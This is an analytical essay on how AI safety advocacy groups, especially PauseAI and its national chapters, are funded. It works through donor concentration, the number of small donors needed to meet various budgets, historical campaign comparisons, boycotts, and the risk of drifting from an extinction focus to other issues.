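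An AI safety group that is good at winning grants might therefore gain more from finding two more foundations than from opening a shop. If it has three equal funders, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, it has a 27% chance of losing at least one that year but only a 0.1% chance of losing all three. The 0.1% figure assumes that the funders leave for separate reasons, which is doubtful if they all hold AI company shares.

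## Could AI safety raise money from the public?

A few large donors have paid for most of PauseAI's work, although it looks like the kind of AI safety group that small donors would fund. It holds protests, has local branches and makes one demand, a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In December 2025 its public donor page listed about €715,000 received since 2023, of which €422,961 (59%) came from the Future of Life Institute. Three donors supplied about 84% of the total, and gifts under €1,000 added very little.

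These shares give PauseAI an effective number of funders of about 2.5, not much better than the 1.8 for the whole field in 2025. The institute relies heavily on Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, so PauseAI, a protest movement with volunteers in more than a dozen countries, probably got much of its money indirectly from his cryptocurrency fortune.

### From volunteers to a payroll

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat group. According to an early, undated roadmap on its website, it had about €90,000 in the bank and almost everyone working on it was a volunteer, so it could continue without new money. Its first expansion would have cost €200,000.

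In autumn 2025, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI advertised four paid posts, including leaders for its British and French chapters. It then had just over 600 members. By mid-2026 it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences, and it had money only until October, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote with da Rui. The grant had made the group more capable, but the group now had staff it could lose if it didn't raise more money.

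The appeal described two larger budgets. About $1 million a year would pay for more organisers, a policy director and PauseAI's first fundraising director, so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing". It would have to raise that money before it could hire the fundraising director. About $3.5 million would pay for its first advertising campaigns and roughly ten times as much support for local chapters.

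Fournes and da Rui say the group has done all its work since 2023 on less than $600,000. That is hard to reconcile with the €715,000 on the donor page, which was worth more than $800,000. PauseAI may not have spent some of the money, or may have passed some on to its chapters. Its first annual report should explain the difference. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the report covers February 2024 to the end of 2025 and was due by mid-2026.

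PauseAI was still active after October. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended its London rally on 21 November, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds. Either way, the movement is growing, since about 300 people marched in February and only a handful came to the first protest in 2023. But volunteers can hold a march even if the global team can't pay its staff. If all 1,000 marchers had given $15 a month, they would have covered 60% of the survival budget.

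### Other appeals to the public

PauseAI has also asked for much smaller sums. In December 2025 it tried to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month each through 2026, and wealthier supporters promised to match what others gave. The donation page showed 15 donors, though there may have been more, because the group asked people making large gifts to use bank transfers. Fifteen people giving €15 a month would have raised only €2,700 in a year.

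The British chapter had more success. It costs about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI's global organisation could support it only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In its own appeal, PauseAI UK reported raising about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, more than three-quarters of its costs. This is the best evidence so far that supporters might pay for a national AI safety campaign. But people give more when a group is about to run out of money, and large gifts from two or three friends could make up most of the £13,000.

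PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter. If 100 members paid €15 a month, they would bring in €18,000 a year, less than a full-time minimum-wage salary in France. So the members must pay much more than that, or the chapter must have other income. PauseAI Australia has received no grants and covers its own costs. Its seven regular volunteers work a total of about 40 hours a week, equivalent to one full-time employee.

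PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders. It also has money from the Future of Life Institute, which lists a $200,000 grant in *PauseAI US* (2026). In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, the founder of PauseAI US says individual donations kept the project going long enough "to even get in the big grant game". Small donations can therefore matter to a new group even if they never become its main income.

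The shared name hurts both groups. One critic of the 2026 appeal refused to give to either because the critic thought PauseAI US's leader had made unfair personal attacks on people who deal with AI companies. Another reader liked the leader's hostility to those companies and was looking for groups that wouldn't soon receive a lot of money from Anthropic.

Humans in Control, founded in January 2026 by Vael Gates, wants to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 American election. The group asks for small or large donations in *Announcing Humans in Control*. It has a charitable arm and a political arm, and the political arm can do work involving candidates that American law forbids charities to fund. Small donors could pay for this work, which foundations can't.

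However, rich individuals and companies have also paid for politics. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The money raised in those ten days would have covered PauseAI's survival budget for 66 years. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million in February. By October, groups like Public First Action had become a major source of money in the congressional elections, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

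Little of this reached local organisers. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates had founded one of these groups and so had an interest in the claim, but PauseAI's accounts support it.

### How many donors it would take

A donor who gives $15 a month gives $180 a year. If no donors stopped giving and fundraising cost nothing, PauseAI would need about 1,700 such donors to survive, 5,600 for its middle budget and 19,400 for its largest. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and matching that would take 2.3 million donors.

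Real donors leave, and replacing them costs money. Suppose a share *a* of donors leaves each year and the group recruits as many new ones. At Greenfield's costs of $1.25 per dollar raised from new donors and 20 cents per dollar from existing ones, each place on the donor list yields 180 × (1 − 1.25*a* − 0.2(1 − *a*)) dollars a year for the group's work.

The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools gift records from thousands of American charities, has found in recent years that about 57% of one year's donors don't give again the next. That figure includes many people who only meant to give once, and monthly donors usually stay longer. A 30% annual loss is a more hopeful assumption for monthly donors.

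| Yearly budget | No losses or costs | 30% leave each year | 57% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (PauseAI survives) | 1,700 | 3,400 | 8,300 |
| $1 million (its plan) | 5,600 | 11,500 | 27,600 |
| $3.5 million (its largest plan) | 19,400 | 40,100 | 96,500 |
| $409 million (Coefficient in 2025) | 2.3 million | 4.7 million | 11.3 million |

Small donors are not going to replace Coefficient, the field's largest funder. Even with the lower loss rate, matching it would take more donors than Greenpeace has worldwide. But small donors could support a campaign group, since that would take 3,400 people, fewer than half the number who give to Greenpeace in Luxembourg.

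Reaching 3,400 donors would be difficult. Recruiting them at $225 each would cost about $770,000, more than PauseAI says it spent in its first three years. They would give about $620,000 in their first year, but the group would have to pay for much of the recruiting before the gifts arrived. Recruiting could also cost more. At the $2.56 per dollar raised that Sargeant and colleagues measured for British direct mail, PauseAI would need about 18,000 donors to survive if 30% left each year. If 57% left, it would lose money however many it recruited.

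PauseAI has a cheaper source of donors in the roughly 200 people who apply to volunteer each month without being sent a letter. If recruiting cost nothing and keeping donors still cost 20 cents per dollar, about 2,100 donors would cover the survival budget. With 30% leaving each year, the group would have to sign up 52 new donors a month, or about a quarter of its applicants. The $1 million budget would require 174 a month, or nearly all its applicants.

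A quarter is a lot to hope for, but not absurd. Greenpeace Luxembourg has about twenty donors for every volunteer, whereas PauseAI seems to have asked its supporters mainly for time. PauseAI was also poorly equipped to ask for money. Until 2026 it could not count how many people took part in its campaigns, and it was still setting up a contact database when it published the appeal.

Raising money from the public is slow. After two years at 52 sign-ups a month, PauseAI would have only about half the donors it needs. Da Rui and Fournes want a movement large enough to matter within two or three years, and Gates thinks new money is needed within weeks. Anyone who expects dangerous AI systems soon has a good reason to prefer one large grant to a mailing list that won't raise much money until 2030.

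### Concern without urgency

Polls suggest that many people worry about AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

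How much people care about AI risk matters more for fundraising than for polling, because answering a pollster costs nothing, while a monthly donor has to care enough to keep giving $15. A politician's staff told one PauseAI volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed widespread concern, but later concluded that people can be worried about something without contacting anyone.

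Signing a petition takes more commitment than holding an opinion but less than donating. By late 2026 about 340,000 people had signed Ekō's *The Human Statement*, which calls for powerful AI to remain under meaningful human control. If 1% of them gave PauseAI $15 a month, it would have 3,400 donors, enough to survive if 30% of them left each year. But the statement is much milder than a demand for a pause, and PauseAI would first need a way to reach the people who signed it.

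### Polio, whales and the bomb

The March of Dimes used posters of children in leg braces, and Greenpeace made its name in the 1970s by filming whalers firing harpoons over its boats. AI safety groups can't photograph victims of human extinction caused by AI, because it hasn't happened.

The Nuclear Freeze grew without current victims, since the war its supporters feared hadn't started, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. AI campaigners have nothing comparable. The most sympathetic victims they could point to are probably children. Hashim and Irwin note that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Those cases might persuade parents to donate to a campaign to protect children from chatbots, but a company could meet that campaign's demands without slowing its research.

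Local branches should carry over better to AI safety. They gave the March of Dimes its door-to-door collectors, and research that da Rui and Fournes cite supports the same approach. Doug McAdam (1986) compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, with people who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. McAdam did not study donations, but a request from a friend also costs much less than one by post.

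PauseAI still has few branches. It has more than fifteen national groups, and the French one started ten local groups in about six months. In Germany, a volunteer who manages local groups full-time helps each new leader plan a first event, travels to the city to hand out flyers, and tries to make sure the group can survive if its leader moves away. Some groups have collapsed after losing their leader this way. This work doesn't raise money yet, but a branch that meets every month can ask its members for dues.

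A pause is also a clear goal, and it closely resembles what the anti-whaling campaign won. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and the ban took effect a few years later. Donors could see what they were paying for and, eventually, that they had got most of it. But whaling was a small, shrinking industry, and the ban could still work if a few countries that objected kept whaling. AI is one of the largest industries in the world, and a pause would achieve little if a leading country ignored it.

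This makes the goal harder to sell to donors outside the United States and China. One reader who otherwise liked PauseAI's strategy had not donated because the global organisation works in neither country. Supporters reply that allies can push both governments towards a treaty, and that countries such as Australia trade with one and have good relations with the other. Still, a PauseAI director in Australia initially put the chance of a treaty at about 15%, and has since raised that estimate to a figure still well below half. The March of Dimes also had a low chance of success in 1938, but it could promise donors that patients would be treated in the meantime.

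### T-shirts and cancelled subscriptions

The consumer route has barely started. PauseAI sells merchandise online, but if a T-shirt left $10 after costs, the group would have to sell 30,000 a year to survive on these sales alone. Such products may be more useful as advertisements. Firebell, a membership group that the AI researcher Katja Grace proposed in *Memo* (2026), would encourage members to wear bell earrings and T-shirts as one of many ways to "make noise" about the danger.

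An ordinary brand probably wouldn't want a product tie-in that made customers think about AI disasters while they shopped. A company founded by campaigners, as Working Assets was, might sell access to AI models and donate 1% of what customers paid. On a $20 monthly subscription, that comes to $2.40 a year, so the company would need 125,000 subscribers to raise $300,000 a year. It would also be promoting the product the movement wants to restrain, much as KFC sold fried chicken to pay for cancer research.

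Boycotts have attracted far more people. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to OpenAI's president donating $25 million to a committee supporting Donald Trump, and later to OpenAI's agreement to supply the American military. The organisers claimed that well over a million people had taken part, but their count included people who only shared the message. Claude, Anthropic's competing product, rose to the top of Apple's American download chart.

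A boycott puts pressure on a company but gives the movement no money. If 100,000 people cancel a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI loses $24 million a year in sales. Some of that money may go to another AI company, as it did when people switched to Claude. That might reward the more careful developer, but it doesn't slow the industry.

A campaign could connect the two by asking people to donate when they cancel. Somebody who saves $20 a month by cancelling can give $15 a month and still be better off. If one in ten of those 100,000 people agreed, they would give $1.8 million a year before costs, six times what PauseAI needs to survive. But people who left ChatGPT over Trump or the military might not donate to a campaign about extinction.

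### Would public money change the subject?

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of PauseAI's new members care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. Public campaigns already combine these concerns. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a US-wide protest on 20 October 2026, included a nurses' union, climate campaigners and a women's group as well as Humans in Control. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters in San Francisco rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters.

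Some of these groups will compete with PauseAI for small donors. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes a British movement worried about AI's effects on jobs, communities and the environment. It wants the government to fund assemblies of ordinary citizens with binding powers over AI, and it raises money from memberships as well as foundations. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may prefer it to a group that talks about extinction.

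PauseAI has several safeguards against drifting to other issues. Chapters must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can take away their right to use the name. National chapters refer important press requests to the global communications director. PauseAI UK argues that having its main demand in its name makes the message harder to dilute. PauseAI's Australian director says volunteers bring conversations about data centres back to the risk of human extinction.

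These rules may not always work. PauseAI organised a march in London in February 2026 with groups concerned about present-day harms, and one participant wrote that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI has also run a campaign that starts with people's fears for their jobs and then introduces the larger danger. That may be a sensible way to recruit people, but those who join because they fear for their jobs may expect the group to keep campaigning about jobs.

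Somebody more skilled could also take over the movement. AI companies might respond to public anger by setting up a safety body that they controlled, and use it to block competitors while continuing their own research. Critics compare this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways, but which the railways arguably learned to use against their rivals. PauseAI's volunteers have at least considered the danger. When one suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could exploit them, as polluters had exploited green labels.

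The best reply to both worries is that the public will probably get involved anyway. Without a group focused on the most severe risks, angry people will join groups focused on something else. Grace goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), arguing that involving the public is not very dangerous and that regulating AI too little is a far greater risk than regulating it too much. On that view, a movement that slows AI for the wrong reasons is still useful. This argument will be less persuasive to people who think badly designed rules could increase the danger.

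PauseAI's rules don't affect why people donate. The central organisation can stop a chapter from campaigning about data centres, but it can't stop donors who wanted that campaign from leaving. If half of 3,400 donors left because the group refused to take up their cause, it would lose about $300,000 a year, as much as its whole survival budget. Donors may be more committed to preventing extinction than people who merely join, since the group's name makes its goal clear. PauseAI could find out cheaply by asking each new donor which danger made them give and checking who still donates a year later.
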